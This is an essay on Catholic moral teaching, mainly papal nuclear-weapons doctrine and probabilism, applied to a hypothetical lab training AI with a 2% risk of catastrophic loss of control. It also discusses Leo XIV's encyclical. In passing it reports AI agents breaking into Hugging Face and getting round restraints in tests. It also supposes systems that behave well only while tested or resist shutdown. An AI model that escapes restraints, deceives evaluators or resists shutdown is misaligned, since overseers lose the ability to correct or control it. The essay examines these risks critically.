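*Antiqua et Nova* comes closest to discussing loss of control in paragraph 45, which is about responsibility. It says that as AI models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". It asks how to make sure that AI systems work for people's good "and not against them", which is more or less what researchers call the alignment problem. But it also says that such systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have given them, and most of the advice in nearby paragraphs is about transparency, regulation and accountability.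 These measures would help after many kinds of failure, provided that someone could still switch the system off.

The note therefore contains the main parts of the argument about loss of control: machines may come to surpass human abilities (paragraph 9), people may lose some of their control over them (paragraph 45), and humanity's survival could be at stake (paragraph 101). But the note does not combine these into a single warning, so it would be wrong to attribute that warning to the Vatican.

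The general advice in *Antiqua et Nova* also suits smaller dangers better. Paragraph 110 says that people cannot always predict a technology's effects at the start, and recommends that families, companies and governments respond as the effects become clearer. A school that buys a bad tutoring program can follow this advice and replace the program after a year. It is poor advice for a danger to everyone's survival, because by the time the effects were clear, it might be too late to respond.

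## Applying the nuclear tests to advanced AI

Suppose a company plans to train a system that would do most intellectual work better than people do. The directors expect it to find treatments for dementia and many cancers within a few years. Their safety staff estimate a 2 per cent chance that the company will lose control of the system, which will then kill everyone. The directors do not want to harm anybody and intend to use the best safeguards they know of. They also believe that if they hold back, a less careful rival will build something similar.

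An insurer can base a 2 per cent chance of a flood on records of past floods. The safety staff have no such records, so their figure is a judgement, and a colleague might say 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent. The directors still have to take it seriously. If a bridge's engineers gave it a 2 per cent chance of collapsing today, its owner would close it, even if the engineers had relied partly on intuition.

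### Control and medical experiments

In 1954 Pius XII rejected any use of a weapon that would spread evil until people were wholly incapable of controlling it. A fatal loss of control over AI would fit that description. But Pius was thinking of weapons that certainly do harm, and he asked how far the harm would go. The company's system will probably do no such harm. A director could argue that the test forbids him to start a system he expects to escape human control, but not one that will most likely stay under control.

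The word "guarantee" in the same passage counts against him. Pius wanted limits on atomic, biological and chemical warfare that would "guarantee" that its effects went no further than defence required, and the company cannot give such a guarantee. But if the test requires one, it would also close every laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, since none can guarantee that nothing will ever get out. It is safer to conclude that the control test forbids the company to go ahead if it expects to lose control, and leaves the 2 per cent case open.

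Pius also judged only the use of weapons, and the company might say that it is only training a system and can decide later whether to release it. The difference between building and using is fairly clear with a bomb but less clear with AI, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

Later in the same speech Pius XII discussed medical experiments. This part is closer to the company's case because it concerns well-meaning people who take risks to find cures. He had heard conscientious doctors argue that medicine cannot advance unless someone accepts the risks of new methods, and that many operations that were now safe had killed patients in their early years. He agreed that medicine could not do without experiments on living people. If a patient was certain to die and a dangerous treatment had some chance of success, a doctor could try it with the patient's consent.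 But he did not think people could consent to an experiment that, according to authoritative opinion, "could conceivably result in mutilation or suicide", because a man is the custodian of his life and not its owner.

The company would fail this test. A woman with terminal cancer may accept a risky drug because she bears the danger herself, but she may not accept a 2 per cent chance of death on behalf of her neighbours. Humanity as a whole, unlike her, is not dying. The directors could not solve the problem with a worldwide referendum either, because on Pius's view people do not own their lives and so cannot stake them on an experiment, even unanimously.

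The Catechism is less strict than Pius was. It rules out experiments with disproportionate or avoidable risks and requires informed consent, but it can still permit ordinary drug trials. Even these terms are a problem for the company, which has asked nobody outside it for consent and could avoid the risk, at least for a time, by waiting.

### Accident and repeated risk

John XXIII feared that a nuclear war could begin by chance, and Francis gave accidental detonation as one of his reasons for condemning the possession of nuclear weapons. This argument applies to the company almost unchanged, because the disaster could happen without anyone choosing it. The directors' easiest defence, that they mean well, also fails, because most of the rulers John had in mind meant well too.

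Neither pope set a threshold, so their argument does not by itself forbid the training, but it requires the company to reduce the danger and support common rules. The Vatican (2023) quoted John's sentence about chance again in a message for the encyclical's sixtieth anniversary and called for a "profound reform" of the international bodies that states created to manage security.

The argument from accident is stronger if the company plans to repeat the risk. If it trains a new system every year, each with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. If five companies do the same, the chance over their 50 training runs is about 64 per cent. These figures assume that the risks are independent and stay at 2 per cent. The real chance might be lower if companies learn from earlier runs, or higher if the systems improve faster than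 the safeguards. A director who approves one run as an exception should therefore ask whether he would approve the whole series, because his successors and rivals can use the same reasoning.

### The burden of proof in 1983

The American bishops put the burden of proof on those who claimed that a nuclear war could stay limited. The company is in much the same position as the people who made that claim. People have controlled weaker AI systems, but nobody has controlled one that outperforms them at most intellectual work, and the company's own experts doubt that the company can. Under the bishops' rule, the directors must show that a catastrophe won't happen, and may not require their critics to prove that it will.

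The USCCB letter put a series of questions to the strategists, and several of them need only small changes:

- Would the staff have enough information to see that the system was working against them?
- Could they decide to shut it down in time, with investors and rivals pressing them to continue?
- Would safeguards that hold in a test also hold once the system is at work in the world?
- What assurance can the company give against errors, when AI agents have already got round their restraints in a test?

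The company can test its claims more safely than the strategists could. It can train smaller systems first, pay outsiders to provoke failures, and check whether the shutdown procedure still works when a system has a reason to avoid it. But a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The bishops did not define a satisfactory answer, so their rule leaves open how much evidence is enough, though a 2 per cent estimate from the company's own staff is plainly too little.

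The directors cannot claim the leniency that the bishops showed towards deterrence, because giving up an existing deterrent carried its own dangers, while not training a new AI system takes away no protection that people already have.

### The three conditions and the rival company

The bishops' three conditions for tolerating deterrence apply to the directors' argument that a careless rival will build the system if they don't. A government reasons in a similar way when it keeps warheads because its enemy has them. The conditions do not apply to the directors' other argument, which appeals to the company's medical aims.

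The bishops allowed a deterrent only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. By analogy, a company that builds a dangerous system to guard against a reckless rival may use it for that purpose, for example to find and repair flaws in computer networks before the rival's system can exploit them. It may not use the rival's threat as an excuse to take over the market.

They also allowed a government enough weapons to deter and no more. If the directors mainly want to cure diseases, they could train a system that predicts how drugs behave in the body but cannot write software or use the internet. If that would find most of the same treatments, they have no medical reason to build the general system. But "enough" is hard to define in a race between companies. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe study the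 first attempts to control the atomic bomb for lessons about AI. They point out that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. An AI company always has a use for a better system, so companies or governments would have to agree on a stopping point.

The third condition was that deterrence had to lead towards disarmament. The company might meet an equivalent condition if it published its safety findings, admitted inspectors and promised to stop if its rivals did. It would fail if it mainly made its rivals hurry. The Cyprus Mail reports that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed calls for a slowdown in September 2026. By the bishops' standard, these endorsements matter only if the companies build their next systems more slowly or more safely. The bishops set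 no deadline for disarmament, so anyone who adapts their condition to AI should add one.

### Possession after 2017

Francis condemned the mere possession of nuclear weapons, which raises the question of whether the company would do wrong simply by keeping its finished system. A trained AI system is a file of numbers. It cannot do anything unless a computer is running it, whereas a stored warhead can explode in a fire. But a thief can copy the file, and its owner can run it at any time. The argument from accident therefore applies fully to a running system and less strongly to a stored one.

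In the address that the Vatican (2017) published, Francis also objected to fear and false security. Whether these objections apply to AI depends on how its owner uses it. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans does not intimidate anyone, but a government that kept one to threaten its neighbours' electricity supply would come close to what Francis condemned.

So the 2017 standard does not justify condemning all possession of advanced AI. It could support a narrower rule that nobody may keep running a system after learning that they cannot reliably control it. A company that broke this rule would have less excuse than a nuclear power that was slow to disarm, because dismantling warheads safely takes years, while engineers can stop a program and delete its files within hours if they know where all the copies are.

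### Expected deaths

Many people who study extreme risks would approach the case through expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and 2 per cent of that is some 164 million expected deaths. They would weigh those deaths against the lives the company might save.

Suppose the new treatments would save 10 million lives a year for 20 years. Suppose also that the company could halve the risk by waiting two years, and that a purely medical system would save half as many lives with a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe. All these figures are invented.

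| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved in 20 years | Expected deaths | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the general system now | 2% | 196 million | 164 million | +32 million |
| Wait two years | 1% | 178 million | 82 million | +96 million |
| Train a medical system now | 0.01% | 100 million | 0.8 million | +99 million |

On these figures, going ahead is better than doing nothing but worse than either alternative. If the calculation also included people who would otherwise be born in later centuries, going ahead would be far worse than doing nothing. Expected-value reasoning therefore gives the directors less support than they might hope, and in many versions of the case it leads to the same conclusion as the Catholic tests.

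The two approaches differ when the company has no safer alternative and the benefits are large enough to outweigh 164 million expected deaths. Someone who relies only on expected value must then approve the gamble. A Catholic has at least two reasons to hesitate. One is that no possible outcome involves 164 million deaths, because either the company keeps control or everyone dies. After a war that killed 164 million people, survivors could bury the dead and rebuild. If the end of humanity is a separate evil, as Riedener argues from Aquinas, multiplying deaths by a probability omits part of the loss.

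The other reason is that the company would impose the danger on people who have not agreed to it. A defender could answer that most of them would gain. A man of 75 is quite likely to die of cancer, heart disease or dementia, and might gladly accept a 2 per cent risk in return for a cure. But he cannot accept it on behalf of his grandchildren, who have more to lose and can wait longer for the treatment.

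Catholic reasoning weighs harms against benefits, because the principle of double effect requires a good weighty enough to justify the harm. It leaves the weighing to prudence, the virtue of choosing the right means to a good end. Aquinas counted foresight, caution and docility (readiness to learn from others) among its parts. Directors who ask their staff to estimate a danger and then overrule them because the answer is inconvenient lack docility, even if nothing goes wrong. Prudence cannot settle whether a 0.1 per cent risk would be acceptable, but it requires the directors to seek advice from people who disagree with them and to look for a less dangerous way of getting the same medicines.

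### Acting under doubt

In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians debated what people may do when they cannot tell whether a moral law forbids something. Suppose a traveller is unsure whether she has to go to Mass on a particular day, and good theologians disagree. The "safer" opinion is that she must go, since she then runs no risk of sinning. Theologians argued about when she could follow the more permissive opinion, that she need not go.

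| View | When she may follow the permissive opinion | What the Holy See decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tutiorism, or rigorism | Only if it is most probable, or even certain | Rejected it in 1690 |
| Probabiliorism | If it is more probable than the strict opinion | Let it stand in 1680 |
| Probabilism | If it is solidly probable, even if the strict opinion is more so | Let it stand in 1680 |
| Laxism | If it is even slightly probable | Rejected it in 1679 |

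The dates come from *Christian Moral Principles*, by Germain Grisez, who also wrote against deterrence. The American theologian Francis Connell gave the usual reason for rejecting tutiorism: if God had required people to take the strict view in nearly every doubtful case, he would have burdened them intolerably and filled good people's lives with anxiety.

Probabilism allows a person to act on a serious opinion that an act is lawful, even if most experts disagree. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism*, this view applies only when the question is "solely" whether an act is lawful. A director therefore can't use it to defend the training on the grounds that some serious people think it acceptable. Nobody doubts that killing everyone would be wrong. The company's doubt is about a fact, whether the system will escape, and a respectable opinion that it won't is no protection if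 that opinion is mistaken.

In the standard example, a hunter sees something move in the bushes and cannot tell whether it is a deer or a man. He may not shoot merely because it is probably a deer. The Jacques Maritain Center's *Elements of Moral Theology*, a manual by the Anglican John Elmendorf, similarly says that a person obliged to achieve some end may not reject the surer means in favour of one that will only probably work. People still dispute how far such reasoning goes. The former priest Daniel Maguire appealed to probabilism in the debate over abortion, arguing that where there is doubt there is freedom. Human Life International, which campaigns against abortion, treats this as one of the most common errors about the doctrine in *Can Catholics Apply the Principle of Probabilism to Abortion Decisions?*

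The duty to take the safer course cannot forbid every risk to life. Theologians allow driving and vaccination, although any driver might kill a pedestrian and vaccines occasionally cause fatal reactions. A 2 per cent risk is much larger. A hunter who was 98 per cent sure that his target was a deer would still do wrong to fire, partly because he could walk closer and look. Similarly, the company can run tests and wait for better safeguards. Catholic Answers explains the general rule that nobody may act on the less safe view until he has practical certainty that the act is lawful.

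The hunter loses very little by walking closer, whereas sick people will die while the company runs its tests. Caution does real harm here, which is a good reason to work quickly on the tests and on safer kinds of medical AI. Elmendorf forbade doctors to experiment on a patient when they already had a remedy that was almost certain to work. That leaves doctors some freedom to experiment when no remedy exists, but not to endanger everyone else in the hospital. Connell's complaint about intolerable burdens doesn't help the company much either. He was defending ordinary people from endless scruples, and a rule that delays a few training runs by a few wealthy companies would not trouble ordinary people's consciences.

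### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

A critic could accept all this reasoning and still think the nuclear documents are the wrong source for it. Zaidi and Dafoe consider nuclear technology a particularly promising case to study, but they list several ways AI differs from it. Some of these differences weaken the moral comparison, and others make the company's position worse.

The most obvious difference is that a bomb is made to destroy, while AI has many good uses. The popes have made a similar distinction within nuclear technology. Francis repeated that using atomic energy "for purposes of war" was immoral (Vatican 2023). In the May 2026 address quoted by the Arms Control Association, Leo said that AI must serve everyone and the common good, "like nuclear energy". On this view, AI is more like a reactor than a warhead, and governments should license it rather than abolish it.

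That would not help the directors. A power company has to satisfy a regulator before it starts a reactor, and regulators commonly want the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. The risk in the directors' case is two hundred times higher, and the accident would be far worse. The reactor comparison also fits the oldest papal text on the subject, since Pius XII spoke in 1943 of a uranium machine that might run out of control. It is less useful for separating good uses from bad, because a reactor cannot be used as a bomb, while the same AI system may help a chemist design either a drug or a poison.

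A catastrophe from loss of control would also differ in being unintended, so the absolute ban on deliberately killing civilians, the firmest rule in the nuclear documents, does not apply. But the American bishops judged unintended deaths by proportionality, and called it "an inadequate moral posture" to rely only on the immunity of non-combatants. The company still has a duty of care. This duty is less strict than the ban because the company could satisfy it by making the risk small enough, whereas no precaution could make it right to bomb a city's population.

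AI has also caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the world saw what atomic bombs did to cities, while the dangers of AI are more theoretical and can sound far-fetched. Voters are slower to demand rules against a disaster they cannot picture, and reasonable people may assign a lower probability to something that has never happened.

But several of the nuclear warnings also went beyond experience. The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb was tested. No one has seen a full-scale nuclear war, so John Paul II was relying on a forecast when he said in Hiroshima that such a war might destroy humanity. His forecast had a firmer basis than forecasts about AI, because physicists knew the power of the weapons and could calculate many of their effects. That is a reason to be less certain about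 AI, but not to wait for proof. A smaller disaster may give people a warning first, but nobody can count on that, and a total loss of control would leave no one to learn from it.

The fourth moral difference is that companies lead AI development, whereas states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. The case for tolerating deterrence depended on a government's duty to protect its people. A company has no such duty and no authority to decide how much danger a nation should accept, so it has a weaker claim than a nuclear power to keep something dangerous for the sake of security. However, a government can control companies on its territory by ordinary law, such as by requiring a licence for a training run, without a treaty. Treaties become necessary when companies can move abroad, or when a government protects its own companies because it fears a rival's.

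Finally, AI is hard to inspect. Benanti, the Vatican adviser, told Reuters that nuclear weapons have to be kept inside facilities, where "you can count and control them", and that AI "is not this visible". Zaidi and Dafoe agree that governments can verify nuclear developments more easily than developments in AI. Someone can copy an AI system onto a few drives. An inspector looking at a building full of computers cannot tell from outside whether they are predicting the weather or training a dangerous system.

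Benanti's contrast is a little too sharp. The first treaties on strategic weapons limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because satellites could see a silo but not what was inside the missile. Some parts of AI development are similarly easy to see. Training the most capable systems takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city and contain specialised chips that very few companies can make. Inspectors could track the chips and check the largest centres before training starts, when control is easiest. They would be much less likely to find every copy of a finished system.

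### The Baruch Plan

In 1963 John XXIII called for a worldwide authority, established by consent, because separate states could no longer keep the peace. Governments had already discussed such an authority for atomic energy when only one country had the bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, completed an American proposal in March 1946. Under the proposal, an international body would control the dangerous stages of atomic work, starting with uranium mining. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the proposal relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

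The financier Bernard Baruch changed it before he presented it to the United Nations that June. His version called for swift penalties for violators that no country could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first. The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make them fail, including conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945.

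A demand that meets the test of common authority can be morally sound and still fail because the parties cannot agree on who should give up power first. John was probably right that the nuclear danger was too large for separate states, but the people who tried to act on that idea in 1946 could not reach that agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the more hopeful lessons that proposals which would normally seem naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough, and that supporters need not share the same motives. Politicians who think mainly about national power may be essential to success, though their support can be cynical and short-lived. This suggests that the Vatican, in making moral appeals, will need allies who want controls for reasons of national interest. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that a failed attempt carries risks for those who make it, and that one episode is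 a small sample.

More recent writers disagree about what to try next. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, well-targeted controls may be more feasible than giving one body a monopoly. Galilei cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which was much weaker than the body planned in 1946 but carried out a series of partial measures. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, is encouraged by the later Soviet-American talks on strategic weapons, which showed that bitter rivals could cooperate. Its *Cold War to Code War* also describes the power that states give up in arms control as "largely symbolic". Governments are unlikely to agree when inspectors ask to enter data centres that hold military and commercial secrets.

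Partial controls have worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because the world can survive a few failures. The world became more dangerous when another state acquired the bomb, but it did not end. If one uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone, rules that covered nine out of ten developers would give much less protection. Partial measures make most sense while the chips needed to train such a system are scarce and only a few companies can train one, because rules for those companies would cover nearly all the danger.

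### Catholics who work in AI laboratories

Suppose the directors approve the training against the advice of their safety staff, and that this is wrong because the risk is too high. Catholics in the company then have to ask whether they are cooperating in wrongdoing. Cooperation is formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention and material otherwise. This distinction is difficult to apply here because nobody at the company intends any deaths, and the wrong is the decision to expose everyone to the danger.

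A head of research who urges the directors to ignore the estimate shares in that decision and cooperates formally in recklessness, even if she expects everything to go well. An engineer who argued against the training but still keeps the computers running cooperates materially. His work is close to the wrong and the training depends on it, so he needs a very serious reason to continue. The canteen cook also helps, but so remotely that needing to earn a living is a sufficient reason to continue.

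A safety researcher is harder to judge. Her work makes the company less dangerous. But if the directors quote her reports to reassure investors, and would have stopped training without those reports, she is also helping the training go ahead. She could look at how managers responded the last time her team found a problem. If they delayed the release until the team had fixed the problem, she has good reason to stay. If they released the system on schedule anyway, she may be helping the company's reputation more than anyone's safety.

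In 1983 the American bishops admitted to workers in the arms industry that they had no clear answers for them. They expected people to reach different conclusions in conscience. They wanted parishes to support anyone who decided to leave, and offered continuing guidance to those who stayed in the industry or profited from it. This approach would be reasonable for AI workers too, though someone with a mortgage who is thinking of resigning may need financial help as well as sympathy.

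Some scientists had built weapons believing they would make all other weapons obsolete and persuade the world that war was unthinkable. The bishops rejected this hope: "Such efforts have ever proved illusory." "Ever" is too strong, since nuclear weapons may well have prevented a war between the great powers. But the warning applies to AI researchers who join a race because they think careful people should win it. Each laboratory can recruit with the same argument, which speeds up the race.

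A researcher may also reason that someone less scrupulous would replace him if he left. In material cooperation this can count as a reason to stay, provided that it is true and that he uses his position to make the work safer. It cannot excuse formal cooperation, just as a hired killer cannot plead that another man would have taken the job. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not going to have a bomb. His departure did not delay the American bomb, but he had joined only because he feared a German one, and he no longer had a reason that justified the work.

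Some tasks are easier to judge than whole careers. An employee should refuse to hide a risk estimate from the directors or a regulator, or to switch off a safeguard so that training can finish on time. She does not need to know whether the true risk is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent, because complying would in either case deprive other people of the chance to prevent the harm.

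## Why the Vatican has not gone further, and whether it should

None of the main Vatican texts on AI, from the *Rome Call* of 2020 to the encyclical of May 2026, says that building advanced AI is wrong in itself. Francis asked governments to ban the use of autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* says the danger to humanity's survival demands serious attention, then turns to misuse. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) does not discuss superintelligence or the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. It explains that to disarm AI "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity".

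Two passages of the encyclical come closest to a prohibition. In one, Leo XIV wrote that "a slower pace in adopting AI" is sometimes responsible care for the human family. This concerns how fast people adopt AI, though in paragraph 200 he also called for an international framework to curb the technological arms race. In the other, on war, he ruled that people may not leave "lethal or otherwise irreversible" decisions to AI. The rule is unqualified, and "irreversible" could cover more than killing. But it binds people who hand decisions to AI. A system that escapes control makes decisions nobody entrusted to it, so a laboratory could keep this rule and still cause a disaster.

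Benanti, the Vatican adviser, has been blunter. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) quotes his earlier warning that the development of superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". His words have no Church authority, and even he made oversight a condition for developing superintelligence rather than condemning it.

### What the Church has stated and what observers infer

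Leo gave no reason in the encyclical for omitting extinction, so every explanation is partly guesswork, though Church texts state several of the ideas these explanations rely on.

| Possible explanation | What Church texts state | What remains an inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines only imitate intelligence | Stated in *Magnifica Humanitas* 99 | That Leo therefore thinks AI cannot threaten humanity |
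| Present harms come first | Stated in *Antiqua et Nova* 102; *Magnifica Humanitas* 14 warns against unfounded fears | That Leo counts extinction among the unfounded fears |
| Distrust of plans to surpass humanity | Stated in *Magnifica Humanitas* 115 to 117 | That he avoids the subject of superintelligence for this reason |
| Experts disagree | Partly stated: paragraph 98 stresses how little anyone understands AI | That he is waiting for them to agree |
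| Dialogue with companies and governments | Leo has called for dialogue | That he softened the text to protect it |
| Time | Paragraph 176 regrets the Church's slowness over slavery | That a condemnation of some kind will follow |

### Imitation, present harms and the wish to surpass humanity

In paragraph 99 Leo XIV wrote that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and do not understand what they produce. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, considers this the best clue to why the encyclical omits existential risk. He thinks that someone who denies that machines have real intelligence will easily assume they can never challenge humanity's position on earth. *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a long critical commentary, similarly argues that once Leo had classed AI as a mere tool, he no longer had to discuss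 existential risk. The heading of the encyclical's next part gives this some support, since it calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance.

But Vatican officials held much the same view of machine intelligence in January 2025, and they still reported the fear of extinction. Leo also conceded in paragraph 99 that AI often surpasses people in speed and computational capacity. In paragraph 98 he wrote that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, and that nobody fully understands how they work. Researchers give this lack of understanding as one of their main reasons for worrying about control.

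Something that understands nothing can still be dangerous, as a virus that kills millions shows. Haggstrom respects the denial of machine intelligence more from a pope, who can appeal to an immortal soul, than from secular critics who say that AI only predicts the next word. But the lack of a soul would show only that a machine is not a person, and the machine could still break into a power station's computers.

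The priority of present harms has clearer official support. The Pillar's *'Magnifica humanitas'* (2026) notes that Leo signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial society and labour. The new encyclical covers similar subjects, including lost jobs, badly paid moderators who sift through disturbing content, and workers who extract rare earth materials for a pittance. These people are suffering now, however AI develops. The Catholic Herald (2026) quotes the technology site TechCrunch as saying that "AI is the hook" and that Leo's real concerns are older.

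This explains why Leo gave less space to remote dangers, but not why he gave none to extinction in a letter of around 38,000 words. John XXIII and the Council complained that the arms race was already hurting the poor, and in the same texts warned of a war that had not happened. Leo also probably does not consider the fear of catastrophe unfounded, since Dulle reports that he said in September that "we can't just sit back".

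Paragraphs 115 to 117 concern transhumanism and posthumanism, which *Antiqua et Nova* had already criticised. The Pillar reports that Leo drew here on a February 2026 document from the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians that advises the Vatican. He objected that people who see humanity as something to surpass find it easier to treat some lives as less useful or less worthy. A pope who thinks this way may not want to warn about superintelligence, because he would be accepting its promoters' claim that they can build it.

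However, the same distrust gives Leo XIV a reason to condemn the attempt. He wrote that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". A company that tries to build something better than people at all intellectual work is attempting at least part of that. He could object to the attempt without believing it will succeed.

### Experts, companies and time

Leo XIV warned in paragraph 98 that anything people write about AI may soon be out of date, which is a good reason for a pope to avoid technical forecasts. The scientists' declaration of 1982 gave John Paul II firmer support for what he said about nuclear war, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether a fatal loss of control is possible.

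But that disagreement would count against the companies under the American bishops' rule on the burden of proof. Leo could also ask the Pontifical Academy of Sciences for a study, as John Paul did. Disagreement among experts is a reason to consult them, and Leo could report it without having to settle it.

The wish for dialogue is harder to assess. *Magnifica Humanitas*, Ayetan's account of the presentation for the African bishops' association, reports that Leo called for a global conversation between technology experts and ordinary people. The audience also heard the advice "Let's not fear artificial intelligence". One of the speakers was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. One might infer that Leo avoided harsher language to keep such people talking to him. John Paul set a precedent when he held back the Academy's report on missile defence for diplomatic reasons.

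Still, PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) points out that Leo criticised the companies while he had Anthropic as a guest. Olah seemed to want more such criticism, and told the audience that the world needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", according to Fortune (2026). Several AI chief executives have warned of catastrophe, so Leo would hardly have offended them by mentioning it. The explanation is more plausible for governments, particularly the American one, which rejects a pause in development.

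Another reason is that the Church usually moves slowly. Francis condemned possessing nuclear weapons seventy-two years after Hiroshima, and Pius XII took about nine years to state his control test. Leo published his encyclical three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by that standard the Vatican has been quick with AI. Francis also had decades of false alarms and broken promises to judge by, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

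The nuclear delay is a poor model, though. Humanity got through those 72 years partly by luck, and a serious loss of control over AI might leave no time for a second document. In paragraph 176 Leo regretted that the Church had taken 18 centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery is incompatible with human dignity, and he asked for pardon. That apology makes it awkward to defend another delay by pointing to tradition.

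Readers who commented on *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* suggested another explanation, but cited no Vatican text for it. One wrote that in the Catholic view humanity cannot destroy itself, because it has to last until the Second Coming. Another thought that nuclear war might fit that belief but that an AI takeover hardly could. The explanation is probably wrong about Leo, because John Paul II also believed in the Second Coming, and in Hiroshima he treated the destruction of humanity as a real possibility.

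Leo's caution about forecasts and his choice of *Rerum Novarum* as a model probably explain most of the omission. Both explanations fit what he wrote, and neither implies that he thinks the danger is unreal.

### Whether Leo should have given a direct warning

AI safety advocates have lobbied the Vatican. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* mentions activists who petitioned Leo to take civilisation-ending AI more seriously, and Religion News Service describes a December visit by the mathematician Po-Shen Loh, who hoped to work with the Church.

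Many of those who wanted a direct warning liked much of the encyclical. Haggstrom welcomed its call for political involvement that could slow AI down, but thought its worst flaw was that it didn't mention existential risk. He argued that leaving the subject out of such a wide-ranging text on AI implies that the risk is too remote or speculative to deserve serious attention. Transformer, which covers AI policy, compared parts of the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022. It criticized Leo for recommending retraining for people who lose their jobs, which it said may help if unemployment rises a little but not if AI replaces most workers. It also found his language softer than that of *Antiqua et Nova* and Benanti's warning.

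Some Catholics also wanted a firmer text, though not always for the same reasons. In the essay "*Magnifica Humanitas*: The Encyclical That Almost Said No", Engels praised Leo's courage but thought the Church flinched at "the question that matters most".

Haggstrom's point about silence is persuasive. A bishop who reads the whole encyclical to learn what is dangerous about AI will find warnings about surveillance, unemployment and killer drones. He could reasonably conclude that Leo had considered loss of control and dismissed it, when Leo may only have thought it outside his competence. Leo could have prevented this misunderstanding by adding a paragraph that reported the concern and acknowledged that experts disagree.

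A reader of the Transformer article gave a sensible reason for restraint. Nobody knows whether AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate or soon level off, and the reader thought a warning many people found exaggerated could backfire. If Leo predicted a catastrophe and AI then stalled, people might also stop listening to him about jobs and weapons. But he can warn of a danger without predicting that it will happen, as John Paul did when he said nuclear war might destroy humanity. The absence of such a war has not discredited John Paul.

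Others suspect that talk of catastrophe helps the companies. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) calls the encyclical "extremely sensible", despite that headline, and contrasts it with what the scholar Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", dire warnings about a technology that serve as advertising for it. The suspicion is fair, because an executive who says his product could end the world is also saying it is extraordinarily powerful. But the warning could still be true. If a chemical company's share price rose after it said its plant might explode, inspectors would still have to check the tanks. Some people who give these warnings, such as Bengio, also oppose the companies' race.

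*The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, presents the fear of rogue AI as science fiction that distracts policymakers from slow, accumulating harms. This concern is valid because attention and money are limited. But some measures address both kinds of harm. For example, an outside team can test a new system before its release to see whether it treats poor applicants unfairly and whether it resists being shut down. "Science fiction" is also too dismissive after the Hugging Face incident, though a disaster that kills everyone remains hypothetical.

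Supporters of Leo's approach have a better argument than any of these. Catholic thinkers quoted in National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026) praised him for judging AI by principles such as solidarity and the common good. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* argues that he achieved his aim by describing AI's risks in these terms. Companies and governments take chances with safety largely because they are competing for dominance. If Leo persuades them to stop competing, he makes extinction less likely without having to convince anyone that it is possible.

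Even so, fairness and cooperation would not be enough. If all the world's governments built an advanced AI system together, shared its benefits with the poorest countries and debated its values in public, they would meet most of Leo XIV's demands but could still lose control of the system. In paragraph 107, he worried that those who control AI "will impose their own moral vision" on everyone else. Many safety researchers worry that nobody knows how to make a very capable system follow any moral vision. Leo's warning about power applies only if someone is in control, so it cannot replace a warning about losing control.

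### Whether he should condemn superintelligence

A condemnation would go further than a warning, because Leo would be telling people not to build the technology at all. Supporters of a condemnation could cite Francis, who condemned the possession of nuclear weapons partly because they endanger everyone even when their owners mean well. A condemnation would also help Catholic engineers who work on AI, who now have to work out from a letter about nuclear strategy whether they can morally keep their jobs.

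One objection to going further is that it would achieve little. Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (2026) points out that the Vatican cannot regulate AI, write safety standards or police data centres, and Francis's condemnation of nuclear weapons has not led any nuclear-armed state to join the ban treaty. But popes also teach to guide consciences, and they don't usually wait until governments are ready to obey. AI companies may be more open to moral pressure than armies are, because they depend on specialists who can easily find other work.

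A more serious problem is that nobody agrees on what a condemnation would cover. An inspector can recognise a warhead, but there is no accepted point at which a capable system becomes superintelligent, so a company could always say that its latest model fell just short. And if researchers later found a reliable way to control such systems, a flat ban would keep treatments from sick people without protecting anyone.

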